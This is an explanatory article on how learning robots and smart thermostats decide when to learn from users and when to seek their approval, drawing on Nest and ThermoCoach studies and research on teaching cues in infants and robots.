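# How robots tell when to learn from a situation, and when they should ask the user to approve it

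## Learning after delivery and the two decisions it requires

A robot learns when its experience changes how it will act later. Most of that experience usually comes before delivery, when engineers train the robot's software on recorded or simulated examples and test the result. This works less well for homes, schools and care settings, because much of what a robot needs to know there, such as whose mug this is, when the baby sleeps or how a particular teacher runs a lesson, appears in no training set. Researchers therefore also work on robots that keep learning in use, a field called continual learning or lifelong learning.

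A robot is vacuuming a living room while someone reads there. The person tells it to stop, and it does. It could learn nothing from this and start again at the same hour tomorrow, learn never to vacuum, or learn not to vacuum while someone is reading, which is presumably what the person wanted. The robot has obeyed in all three cases, but they differ in the update, which is the lasting change, if any, to what it will do later.

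The example contains two decisions. The first is whether to learn from the situation and, if so, in which contexts the lesson applies. Context here means circumstances such as who is present and what they are doing. The second decision is whether a person should approve the update before it takes effect. The first four of the eight cases below, from a learning thermostat to robots that detect a change in their surroundings, concern recognising a lesson. The other four, from robots that ask when unsure to approval requests that people stop reading, concern asking the user.

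### Why training before delivery is not enough

According to *Continual Learning for Affective Robotics* (Churamani, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020), developers usually train a model in isolation on a dataset they consider large enough, and then apply it in the world. This method assumes a stationary distribution, meaning that the situations the robot meets in use resemble those in the training set in kind and frequency. The paper is about robots that respond to people's emotional signals, but a vacuuming robot has the same difficulty, since each new household shifts the distribution. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that grew out of three workshops, also starts from the premise that robots will meet situations nobody foresaw and will always need some adjustment to their users' preferences.

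*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that collecting more data from homes is expensive and slow and risks exposing private information, and proposes that users teach the robot on site instead. Some of what the robot needs to learn is also specific to a home and its users. *EgoAsk* (2026) gives as examples who owns which objects, the norms for handling other people's belongings, and where each user prefers things to go.

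Social norms raise a further problem, because the same scene can call for opposite behaviour in different rooms. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) points out that starting a conversation may be welcome in a crowded living room but disruptive in a crowded office. The study used synthetic images of a living room and five office spaces, for which people had rated how appropriate nine robot actions, including vacuuming, would be. Three small vision-language models (general-purpose programs that take in images and text), not trained on these ratings, produced scores that correlated with the human ones at 0.22, 0.05 and −0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. A network trained on rated scenes, one room after another, reached 0.55. The three models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about how a large one would do, but even a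 large one would not know whether a particular person minds the noise of vacuuming.

Robots that learn in use face what engineers call catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons overwrite old ones. A common remedy is rehearsal. The robot stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones each time it trains. In the experiment by Karpinski and colleagues, storing 60 scenes cut the average rise in error on earlier rooms from 0.08 to 0.02. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulation framework for household robots, includes a similar test of skills in four phases. The test starts with 65 elementary tasks, adds 20 longer ones in each later phase, and rechecks all the earlier tasks every time.

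Learning after delivery also happens without the engineers who, at the factory, choose the examples, check the labels and test the outcome. In the home, the robot gets examples one at a time, in an order nobody chose, and the label may be a single irritated word from the user.

### What changes when a robot learns

A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses an action in each state, where a state is the robot's description of the present moment. "If the carpet is dirty and the battery is full, vacuum" is part of a policy. A policy is often based on an objective, which is a weighted list of things the robot tries to achieve or avoid. For example, it might add points for a clean floor and subtract points for disturbing people. Engineers also call the objective a reward function or, with the signs reversed, a cost function. An update to the objective can affect more tasks than an update to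 one rule in the policy. A robot that changes only its vacuuming rule will keep mopping around the feet of someone who is reading, but one that puts more weight on disturbance may also change how it mops and carries chairs.

People supply the evidence in several forms. In a demonstration, a person shows the robot the behaviour by performing it or by guiding the robot through it. In a correction, a person changes what the robot is doing, for example by pushing it or replacing its action. Baraka and colleagues add evaluation, which only grades the behaviour as good or bad, and ranking, which orders several attempts. The reader's "stop" is somewhere between a correction and an evaluation, because it ends the current action without indicating what the robot should have done instead.

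### One stop as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to extract a lesson from so thin a signal. They treat an intervention as a choice among options, even when nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, and preferred that it stay where it was for the rest of the time. The robot can then work out which objectives would make that choice likely. For a candidate objective r, the model is

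P(stop | r) = exp(β·r(stop)) / [exp(β·r(stop)) + exp(β·r(carry on))]

Here r(stop) and r(carry on) are the objective's scores for the two outcomes, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 0, both choices are equally likely whatever the scores, so the robot can learn nothing from the choice. At β = 1, the chance of a stop is 90 per cent if stopping scores 2.2 points higher than carrying on, and 10 per cent if it scores 2.2 points lower.

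The robot uses these chances to update its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each explanation beforehand by the chance of a stop under that explanation, then rescales the products so they add up to one. The starting figures here are invented, and so is the second observation, in which the same person is in the room the next day, not reading, and lets the robot vacuum.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of a stop | After the stop | After the next day |
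|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person does not mind vacuuming; the stop had a passing cause | 60% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| The person minds vacuuming at any time | 10% | 90% | 21% | 3% |
| The person minds vacuuming while someone reads | 30% | 90% | 64% | 79% |

For the last row, the first step is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27; the three products add up to 0.42, and 0.27 / 0.42 is 64 per cent. The stop alone makes a passing cause unlikely, but it was equally likely under "never" and "not while someone reads", so the second remains three times as probable as the first. The uneventful day helps distinguish them, but only because the person was there and could have objected.

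Jeon and colleagues give two cautions. First, the form of the intervention is also a choice, and a robot that ignores it loses evidence. A user who is reading and says only "stop", when they could have said "not while I'm reading", may have meant something less specific. Second, if the robot's model of the person is wrong, the objective it infers can be worse than one a designer would have written by hand.

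### Where the lesson holds

The calculation took for granted that "while someone reads" was among the explanations. It need not be. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated 1,000 simulated living-room scenes and collected 15 ratings per scene of how appropriate various robot actions would be. People rated vacuuming as less appropriate when the robot was very close to someone. Perhaps, then, the reader objects to the distance and would not mind a robot at the far end of the room. The network that learned from these ratings received 29 numbers per scene, among them the distance to the nearest people, the number of people on the sofa and whether music was playing. None of the 29 describes what anyone is doing. Such a robot could learn to stay away from people, or from occupied sofas, but a rule about reading is beyond it. (The raters were also judging still pictures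 on a crowdsourcing site, with nobody vacuuming around them.)

Even a robot that can represent the right context may fail to keep it. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During the illness, objects move, such as a glass from the kitchen to the bedside. The robot has to find objects without being told about the illness. In some versions, a language model wrote nightly notes about the home. A week after the first recovery, those versions held a total of 426 notes across ten households that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None of the notes mentioned that anyone was sick, and most gave the location with a time of day or the word "always".

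The missing context reduced accuracy, at least in a smaller run of three households. A simple rule kept every room where the robot had seen an object, and its first-guess accuracy fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and by 31 on the first day of the second. The accuracy of a version that kept only notes fell by 51 points and then 48. With three households, Wang and Srivastava claim only the direction of the effect. They also told one note-writing version the cause directly, but in seven of eight runs a later update deleted that information. A vacuuming robot with this kind of memory might well remember that someone stopped it at eight in the evening but forget the book.

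### Four requests that look alike

The second decision concerns approval. In ordinary use, "asking for approval" can refer to at least four different requests that a robot might make of the user.

| Request | In the vacuum example | What a "yes" settles |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to act | "May I vacuum now?" | This one run |
| Information, also called a query | "Did you stop me because you were reading?" | A point of fact; the robot must still decide what to learn from it |
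| Approval of an update | "From now on I won't vacuum while someone reads. Is that right?" | What the robot will do on later days |
| Consent to record data | "May I store camera images of this room?" | What the robot may keep, whatever it then learns |

The two decisions need separate answers. Someone who permits vacuuming on one Tuesday evening has not agreed to vacuuming every Tuesday, and a robot that treats the permission as a lesson has made an update nobody approved. Consenting to a camera gives people even less control over the robot's behaviour. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) calls for clear consent, as well as safe ways to undo adaptations, an account of how behaviour changed, and a means for residents or caregivers to pause, reset or override the system. It also calls for separate permissions for residents, family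 and staff. Separate permissions matter for vacuuming too, because the person who wants the floor clean may not be the person trying to read in the room.

A robot may need to ask one person for information and another for approval. Baraka and colleagues imagine a household robot that asks the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car, because each knows the most about that subject. But someone who knows the answer may not have the authority to change the robot's behaviour for everyone else.

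*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) argues that letting people guide or validate the robot's learning at key points can preserve their autonomy and make the system more transparent. However, asking for approval also slows the robot down, people contradict themselves and change their minds, and it is unclear whether they stay engaged over time. The paper is conceptual and does not measure these effects. It also describes customisation, in which the user sets the behaviour directly, for example by entering quiet hours. The robot then doesn't have to infer anything or submit an update for approval, but the user has to foresee the problem and find the right setting.

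### Two errors that pull against each other

A robot can learn from something it should have ignored. Suppose the person reading tells it to stop vacuuming because the telephone rang and they want quiet for a minute. If the robot concludes that it shouldn't vacuum whenever they read, the carpet gets cleaned less often. This error often goes unnoticed, because once the robot stops vacuuming during reading, the person has no chance to show that they wouldn't have minded. A robot can also ignore something it should have learned. This error is easy to notice, because the person has to say "stop" every evening.

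With the same evidence, making a robot less likely to learn a false preference makes it more likely to miss a real one. If the robot changes its behaviour once an explanation passes 60 per cent, a single stop is enough for an update in the table above, where it took "not while someone reads" to 64 per cent. A more cautious designer might assume that people's interventions are less reliable and halve β to 0.5. The same stop then takes that explanation only to 50 per cent, and the robot waits. The telephone call no longer misleads it, but a reader who really does mind must stop it a second time before the explanation reaches 64 per cent. The choice of β therefore trades off two properties that Baraka and colleagues want from a learning robot: robustness, so that small variations in human input do not cause large changes in behaviour, and adaptation, so that the robot follows when the input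 really has changed.

No single setting is likely to suit every lesson. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) starts from the claim that personalisation helps only in some cases. Its robot combines what is usual across a population with what fits the particular resident, and the balance between them varies by object.

To make both errors less often, a robot needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under the others. A robot that detects the ringing telephone has such evidence, but Baraka and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on separating teaching from everything else that happens around a robot, since most studies take place in laboratories. The robot can also get evidence by asking the reader, but this means interrupting someone again who has just objected to the first interruption.

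## A thermostat that learned from exceptions

The Nest, a wall thermostat that went on sale in the United States in October 2011, gave researchers an early chance to study households that had a device that kept learning after it was sold. Few people would call it a robot, but it raised the same two questions of when to learn and when to ask. The first model applied its updates without asking. The studies of that model are more than a decade old, and Google's current model works differently.

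### How the first Nest built a schedule

The Nest Learning Thermostat had a feature called Auto-Schedule, which made a weekly temperature schedule from the changes people made by hand. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports that the first schedule took about a week and that the thermostat kept adapting it afterwards. The manufacturer, Nest Labs, called the algorithm proprietary in *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) and disclosed little more about it, but said it would benefit "the vast majority who train the thermostat wisely".

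A second feature, Auto-Away, used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat overrode the schedule and switched to an energy-saving temperature the user had set. The sensor seems to have contributed little to the schedule itself. Yang and Newman describe the learning as based only on control changes, though Nest Labs later mentioned "other sensor data" without specifying which.

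Nest Labs explained two of its design choices in *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), a paper on a redesign of the feature. In trials before launch, users were unhappy when the thermostat saved energy by moving to a temperature they had never set, so the company restricted Auto-Schedule to temperatures that someone in the house had chosen. Users who started with a ready-made schedule also adjusted it so much that they wasted more energy than users who started with none. The company therefore shipped the thermostat with an empty schedule and made it adapt quickly at first. Both choices protect people from the designers' assumptions, but the second gives a lot of weight to whatever they do in the first few days. One owner in Yang and Newman's study spent his first week turning the dial for fun, then found that his schedule was "all over the map".

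### The daughter's visit

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept a three-week diary of when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. The sample leaned heavily towards enthusiasts. A man was mainly in charge of the thermostat in 18 of the 19 households, and the participants tended to be affluent and technically skilled. If these people had trouble with the thermostat's learning, other buyers probably would have too, perhaps with less patience for workarounds.

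In one Californian household, the main user said in February 2012 that the Nest worked well. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to visit, and the family turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat then treated the lower setting as one they would want every day. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he told the interviewers.

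Suppose the family usually kept the house at 76°F (24°C) in the evening but chose 72°F (22°C) during the visit. Each evening of the visit, the thermostat recorded a change to 72°F at about six o'clock. It would have recorded the same change if the family had come to prefer cooler evenings. Its schedule contained only days, times and temperatures, so it could not store the condition "while our daughter is here", just as a robot that receives only distances and head counts cannot learn a rule about reading.

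More sensors would have been only a partial fix. Yang and Newman accept that the Nest could have taken guests, humidity and activity in the house into account, but they argue that some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They give an example of something only people know: "Mary is pregnant and likes to be warm". The visiting daughter wanted the opposite, so detecting a pregnancy would not be enough for a thermostat to choose between heating and cooling.

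An alternative is to wait until a change repeats. After about the first week, Nest thermostats up to the third generation need at least two similar changes before they learn from them, according to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*. The days on which the user makes those changes determine how many days the new setting applies to.

| Similar changes on | Days on which the schedule then changes |
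|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

This filters out a single change made on a whim, but it does little about changes made by a guest who stays for more than one day. Under these rules, a daughter visiting from Friday to Sunday could change the temperature for the whole following week.

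Once a thermostat has added a mistake to its schedule, users can reinforce it by doing nothing. In the 2014 redesign, Nest Labs made the algorithm count a lack of interaction as a sign that the user is satisfied. This is often correct, but a family that puts on sweaters or sleeps through the colder hours also leaves the dial alone. The company reported that in its own six-week trial, people using the redesigned version edited their schedules 31 per cent less often than a control group, and took this as evidence of better adaptation. Fewer edits could also mean that people were paying less attention. The control group still had the old algorithm but believed it was new, and 36 per cent of them said they preferred the "new" one, compared with 46 per cent of those who had it.

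The first Nest also drew the opposite complaint. One participant called his thermostat "arrogant" because it changed a temperature he had just chosen for the evening. Yang and Newman list nine participants who found that the Nest remembered their settings well enough and eight who found that it did not learn well. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or steady temperatures, while people who adjusted the temperature to changing situations had more trouble. The learning therefore worked best for households with the fewest exceptions, which could also have managed most easily with a fixed schedule.

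### How people worked around it

Most participants left the learning switched on and limited the effects of its mistakes. Several edited the schedule it had learned. One found a learned schedule three days after installation and rewrote it three days later. Others checked the schedule from time to time and deleted odd entries.

Some users changed their own behaviour instead. The owner with the chaotic first schedule erased it, started again and adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day, so that the thermostat would have less to memorise. Another man entered the schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low and forgot to change it before going out. This prevented unintended learning, in which a device learns from behaviour that was not meant to teach it. It also let him control what the rest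 of the household could teach the thermostat.

These workarounds depend on understanding how the device learns, and participants often didn't. A man working at home noticed that the house had warmed to about 80°F (27°C), apparently because Auto-Away had classified it as empty. He switched the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later the air conditioning ran all day while he was out, and he regretted switching Auto-Away off but did not turn it back on. Another participant deleted the temporary changes his Nest had learned, found that it no longer learned anything, and concluded that this was probably his own fault.

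### Three remedies, and who has to remember

Yang and Newman proposed three remedies but did not build or test any of them. The daughter's visit suggests what each would have required of the family.

The first is exception flagging, in which the thermostat learns by default and people mark the inputs it should ignore. Such a flag would be easy to build, but whoever turned the temperature down for the daughter would have had to realise at the time that the thermostat might repeat the change and that this occasion was an exception. That person may not have been the enthusiast who installed the device, and could have been the daughter herself. Yang and Newman found that other members of the household often used the Nest just as they had used their previous thermostat.

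People may also not know at the time whether a change is temporary, since a week's visit can turn into a stay of several months. Yang and Newman acknowledge this and suggest that exceptions might be easier to recognise in retrospect, but it is unclear when a system should ask people to review what they did. A flag has another drawback that they do not discuss. The thermostat learns nothing from a flagged change, although the family might well want the same temperature on the daughter's next visit.

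The second remedy, incidental intelligibility, means explaining the system in small pieces while people are using it for something else. When the family turned the dial, for example, the display could have shown that the new temperature would apply every day from then on. Nobody has to remember anything, and the explanation reaches whoever is at the thermostat, including a guest. This approach fits the finding that people rarely wanted to understand the learning until something went wrong. But the family would still have needed a way to refuse the change on the spot, so this remedy is probably most useful combined with a flag.

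With the third, constrained engagement, people occasionally give the system thoughtful input and check what it does, but this takes little enough effort for a household that may one day have dozens of such devices. Someone in the family would have had to look over the schedule after the daughter left. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly got constrained engagement right, because people enjoyed using it and checked on it.

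The enjoyment did not last. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi went back to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation for *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014). Many participants could not remember when they had last looked at their schedules. When the interviewers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households discovered that the thermostat was not working as they had believed. One woman said that it sensed when the family was home and adjusted itself to their wishes. Her husband then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule. A safeguard that relies on people checking unprompted is therefore weakest after a year or so, when a wrongly learned setting could stay in the schedule for months.

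### ThermoCoach: a choice of schedules

If a system contacts people when it has something to propose, they don't have to remember to check it. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (2016), studied one such system, ThermoCoach, in Virginia homes in the summer of 2014. For six weeks, motion sensors and Bluetooth tags recorded when people were at home. ThermoCoach used these records to estimate how likely the house was to be occupied at each time of day, and looked for hours when the air conditioning could run less.

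It then sent the household an email comparing the current schedule with three alternatives. The mildest was expected to save 5 per cent with barely any change in comfort, and the most aggressive was expected to save 10 per cent with a loss of comfort. The household could activate a schedule with one click or open a page to edit it. If nobody clicked, the thermostat kept the current schedule. This is explicit approval, in which an update takes effect only after a person approves it.

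All 36 households in the interview study had Nest thermostats. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, a second used the Nest's own learning and Auto-Away, and a third, of 13 homes, programmed it by hand but also received the ThermoCoach email. Eight of those 13 adopted a new schedule. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7 per cent more energy than the group that only programmed by hand and 12.4 per cent more than the group with automatic learning. Fifteen of the 36 homes had begun with a single temperature around the clock. The six of these that received the email all adopted a schedule with energy-saving periods, and none of the other nine changed their schedule.

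However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking. ThermoCoach looked for ways to save energy, whereas the Nest learned from what people had done, often for comfort. The study also had no group in which ThermoCoach applied its best schedule without asking. That version might have saved more energy, or it might have annoyed people into switching it off. The participants were also highly educated and mostly keen to save energy.

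The interviews are more informative about approval than the energy figures are. Five households rejected all the proposals and four edited one before activating it, often for reasons the sensors could not have detected. One woman kept rabbits and refused to let the house reach 87°F (31°C) while she was out. Another rejected a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flushes. A third chose the mildest schedule because her husband was at home for the summer with an injury. Like the daughter's visit, the injury was temporary, but this time someone who knew about it made the decision. The schedule would still need changing once he recovered.

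A user's approval was less informative. One participant, whom Yang and colleagues call Liz, accepted a schedule that let the house warm to 83°F (28°C) at certain times. She had not expected so high a setting and turned it down whenever she saw it on the thermostat. She did not realise until the final interview that it came from the schedule she had approved. ThermoCoach sent only one set of proposals, so her repeated corrections did not change the schedule. Automatic learning might have handled this better. Liz suggested a compromise, in which the system would detect repeated overrides of an approved schedule and propose a new one.

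In another home, a technical fault kept the chosen schedule from starting, and that family also did not notice until the final interview. Two participants said they had been too busy to respond, and one of them did not remember receiving the email. Each household received only one email, so the study cannot show how people would respond to such requests every week.

### What the current Nest does with a lesson

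Owners of Google's fourth-generation Nest can choose whether to approve what it learns. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three settings for Smart Schedule, which replaced Auto-Schedule. On Automatic, the thermostat changes the schedule and then notifies the user of what it changed. On Suggestions, it proposes changes and makes them only if the user accepts them in the Google Home app. On Off, it leaves the schedule alone. Google does not state there which setting is the default.

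Suggestions partly solve the timing problem of exception flagging. The family can turn the dial for the daughter without thinking about what the thermostat will learn, and the question comes later, when there is an update to judge. A sample notification in a Google guide hosted by Siglers, a distributor, reads "Update Comfort temp to 70?", with the explanation "We noticed you like it a little warmer". The father could reject the equivalent message about cooler evenings if it reached him and he connected it with the visit. The wording would not help him much, because it gives a conclusion about his tastes without the days the evidence came from. If a household receives many such messages, its members may develop approval fatigue, which means they accept requests without examining them.

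The closest thing to an exception flag is a separate function, the temperature hold. Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* recommends it for keeping visitors comfortable, among other uses. The user picks a temperature and an end time, and the thermostat ignores scheduled changes until then. But the user has to think of this beforehand, and a hold lasts at most 24 hours except at energy-saving temperatures, so a week's visit would take at least seven holds. Google does not say whether the thermostat also excludes holds from its learning.

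A family that later discovers the thermostat has learned the wrong lesson can correct the schedule by hand or reset the learning. Google suggests a reset for households whose routine has changed significantly. The reset erases every learned temperature preference, and the user cannot undo it.

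## Recognising that a person is teaching

The first Nest thermostat learned from turns of its dial whether or not anyone meant to teach it. The family who turned the temperature down for their daughter wanted her to be comfortable that evening and probably weren't thinking about the following week. A learning system would make fewer such mistakes if it could tell when a person is deliberately showing it something. Infants seem to be able to do this before they can talk, and some roboticists have tried to copy how they do it.

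### How infants notice a lesson

Adults often begin teaching an infant with a signal that what they do next is for the child's benefit. Psychologists call such signals ostensive cues. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three that infants may recognise from four or five months: eye contact, responding to the infant in turn, and the special way adults speak to babies. According to natural pedagogy, a theory by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, infants take these cues as a sign that someone is about to pass on useful knowledge. *Social cognition* describes an experiment in which infants saw someone switch on a light by touching a box with their head. The infants quickly learned to do the same if the person made eye contact first, but hardly any did so without it.

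However, eye contact may simply attract attention. *Is ostension any more than attention?* (Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues, 2014) found that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze to an object when the adult had first looked down and shivered, without making eye contact, but not when the adult had only looked down. Other evidence favours the theory, including a replication in Vanuatu that *Learning Process of Gaze Following* cites. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found only a few studies that directly compared eye gaze with other ways of attracting attention, and their results were inconsistent.

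A robot designer does not need to settle this dispute. The cues are useful to a robot if adults give them when they teach and leave them out when they don't, but people make eye contact for many other reasons.

### A robot that gives extra weight to eye contact

Mahzoon, Yoshikawa and Ishiguro (2019), in *Ostensive-Cue Sensitive Learning and Exclusive Evaluation of Policies*, built eye contact into a humanoid robot's learning. Each of 48 adults sat across a table from the robot for about 40 minutes and taught it where a toy was. The robot began with random movements and kept count of what followed. It looked for cases in which the person's behaviour and its own action together predicted a result better than either did alone, using the measure

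C = min{ log [p(r′ | s, a, r) / p(r′ | s, r)], log [p(r′ | s, a, r) / p(r′ | a, r)] }

Here s is what the robot observes, such as the direction of the person's gaze, a is the robot's action, and r and r′ are the situation before and after it. Suppose the toy is equally often on the left, in the middle and on the right. If the person looks left and the robot picks at random from its four gaze directions (left, middle, right and the person's face), it finds the toy about a quarter of the time. If the robot looks left regardless of where the person looks, it finds the toy about a third of the time. If both look left, the robot nearly always finds the toy. Dividing this last success rate by each of the other two gives ratios of about 4 and 3, and the smaller one determines C. Once C had stayed above a threshold for long enough, the robot adopted the rule of looking where the person looks.

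In half of the sessions, the robot also responded to eye contact. It stopped moving while the person looked at it, then counted the next experience twice. Across these sessions, it learned to follow the person's gaze to over 90 per cent of the three table positions, compared with about 75 per cent in the others. Learning took an average of 282 of the 800 time steps in a session, instead of 518.

The experiment cannot show whether the pause or the double counting helped, because the robot always did both. Double counting could also make the robot learn false patterns faster. With the eye-contact rule alone, it picked up an average of 3.3 useless skills, compared with 2.2 for the original method, though this difference could be due to chance. More importantly, all the participants were told to teach, and a motion-capture system measured where they were looking. The robot never had to distinguish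 a lesson from a passing glance, so the experiment did not test how well it would do so in a home.

### Pragmatic frames

Eye contact may indicate that a lesson is starting, but not what the lesson is about. In *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction* (2016), Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues propose that robots could get this information from pragmatic frames, an idea they take from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. A pragmatic frame is a recurring pattern of words and actions, such as a greeting, in which each person has a familiar part. A teaching frame also has a place for the new thing being taught.

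Bruner observed a mother who read picture books with her son during his second year. Their frame had six steps.

| Step | What happens | How it helps the child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mother points to a picture and says "Look!" | It picks out one picture on the page |
| 2 | The child looks at it | Both are now attending to the same thing |
| 3 | The mother asks "What's that?" | It shows that she wants a name, not a colour or a number |
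| 4 | The child babbles, smiles or tries a word | He takes his turn, whatever he can manage |
| 5 | The mother says "Yes" | It keeps the exchange going; she rarely corrects him |
| 6 | The mother says "It's a pineapple" | It supplies the new word |

Vollmer and colleagues call the observable order of these steps the frame's syntax. The slot is the step where the new material comes, here step 6, and the learning content is that material, the word "pineapple". They use "meaning" in an unusual sense, for the mental operations the frame sets off in the learner. In this example, the child separates the pictured fruit from the rest of the page and links the word to it. Without a frame, he would have to consider whether "pineapple" referred to the fruit, its colour, the page or the pointing. A familiar frame rules out most of these possibilities, so he can learn from very few examples.

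The mother changed the frame as her son learned. At first she accepted any babble as an answer, later only a sound about as long as a word, and eventually only words. Once he could say "fishy", she asked what the fish was doing.

A vacuuming robot could have its own simple frame for teaching. The user says "Remember this", the robot stops and turns towards them, the user says "Don't vacuum while I'm reading", and the robot repeats the rule. Saying "stop" outside this frame would only end the current run.

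### Robots with one, two or three frames

Vollmer and colleagues examined 15 systems in which robots learned actions or words from people. According to their summary table, seven systems used one frame, seven used two and one used three, although the paper's text gives different counts for two of them. The designers of every system had fixed its frames in advance, and no robot could learn a new one.

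People therefore had to learn the robot's routine. The user taught one humanoid to help assemble a table by saying "Learn", giving commands from a fixed list, confirming each one and finishing with "OK". Another robot stored a demonstration when the teacher raised a left fist. The system with three frames ran on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The user could tell the robot an object's name, ask for the name, or suggest one for the robot to confirm or correct. But the user had to say "Ball" rather than a sentence such as "This is a pretty red ball".

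One system was a partial exception because it worked out which signals meant "right" and "wrong" while learning the task, instead of starting with a list. Infants can do something similar. *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* reports that infants learned to use an unfamiliar cue after it had appeared together with ostensive signals, and kept using it when it appeared alone. A robot with this ability could learn how a particular household starts a lesson.

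The review was selective, and many of the studies it covered tested learning algorithms, so their designers had little reason to build in flexible conversation. It is also ten years old, and Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* that large language models have since removed most of the difficulty with limited vocabulary. A robot today could probably cope with the pretty red ball, but it could understand a sentence without recognising that the speaker is giving a lesson.

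### When the teacher departs from the pattern

One of the reviewed robots, which Calinon and colleagues described in 2010, learned to feed a doll. The experimenter started the recording. A person then guided the robot's arm to move a spoon to a plate of mashed potato and on to the doll's mouth. The experimenter ended the recording and started the learning. After four demonstrations with the plate and mouth in different positions, the robot could make the same movement with them in new places.

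The person teaches the robot the movement between the start and stop signals. The designers had already decided almost everything else: that the positions of the plate and the mouth mattered, that the robot should learn the path of the movement rather than its end point, and that it should treat every demonstration as correct.

Vollmer and colleagues write that someone unfamiliar with this arrangement might show how to grasp the cutlery, or emphasise that a spoon carrying a piece of apple has to stay level while a fork does not. The robot has no way to record either point. The person might also make a wrong movement on purpose, to show what to avoid. The robot would presumably record this as another correct example, and with only four demonstrations it would make up a quarter of the evidence. Without the experimenter, nobody would mark the start of the lesson. These problems follow from the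 design, and the review does not report testing them with untrained users.

Studies of other robots show that such departures cause trouble. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025), 16 people taught a robot long tasks and marked where each part ended. One of them skipped several marks, and when the robot then tried the task on its own, it strayed so far from the expected path that the user asked for a reset. *Stepwise Acquisition of Dialogue Act Through Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that a robot learned slowly from people who organised their teaching differently from what the designers had assumed. It could still learn almost perfectly if they continued long enough, though there were too few participants for a firm conclusion.

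Even when a robot recognises that a person is teaching, the teaching may not suit the robot. Parents often help a child learn by repeating an action many times with small changes. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) points out that such repetition produces clusters of similar examples, while some learning algorithms need examples in random order.

### Working out the lesson together

Vollmer, Leidner and colleagues (2023), in *From Interactive to Co-Constructive Task Learning*, want robots to help shape the lesson. In co-constructive task learning, teacher and learner settle the goal, their roles and their way of communicating as they go. They mention a user with a broken arm who needs a robot to hold the bread while she cuts it. Suppose she explains this and the robot grips the loaf in the middle, where the knife has to go. She can infer that it has understood "hold the bread" but not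 why, and use that to decide what to teach next. She moves its hand to the end of the loaf, explains that she needs room for the knife, and watches what it does with the next loaf.

The evidence for this proposal comes from experiments on parts of the process. People adjusted their demonstrations to a robot's gaze and its previous attempts, and they tried to regain the attention of a robot that looked away. They inferred how a robot had interpreted the task from whether it copied the exact path of a movement or only reached the same end point. In another experiment, a robot learned a movement better when untrained people gave feedback by comparing its attempts than when they scored each one separately.

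These findings suggest that people would do their part, but it is much less certain that a robot can do its part, because Vollmer, Leidner and colleagues do not test a complete system and say there is no detailed plan yet for building one. They also warn that human-like signals such as gaze can mislead people about how a robot works. In the bread example, a robot that nodded and looked at the knife might convince the user that it had understood, so she would stop teaching too early.

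Scheibl and colleagues write that KnowRob, a system for robot knowledge and reasoning, would still need to recognise when a teaching episode begins and ends, among other abilities, to support co-constructive learning. To detect the beginning, they want the robot to notice that it lacks some knowledge. Similarly, the robot in *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue* (2024) asks for a demonstration when someone requests a sandwich and it lacks a skill such as pouring pepper. It doesn't have to guess whether the person is teaching, because it started the lesson itself. But this only works for gaps that the robot can detect, and a vacuuming robot that already knows how to vacuum has no obvious reason to ask about reading.

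### Detecting the intention to teach

Several recent systems use similar signals to infer intentions other than teaching. *HEIR* (2026) combines a spoken instruction with gaze and camera images to work out what a person wants an assistive robot to do. *MINT-RVAE* (2025) uses body pose and emotion to predict whether someone intends to interact with a robot. Accuracy on either task would not show how well a robot can recognise teaching. Someone who asks a robot for a cup intends to interact with it and wants it to do something, but may not want it to change its later behaviour.

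Gaze is a particularly ambiguous sign of teaching because people look at an object they are handling whether or not they are teaching. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) does describe gaze as useful, because people produce it without trying and it shows what they are attending to.

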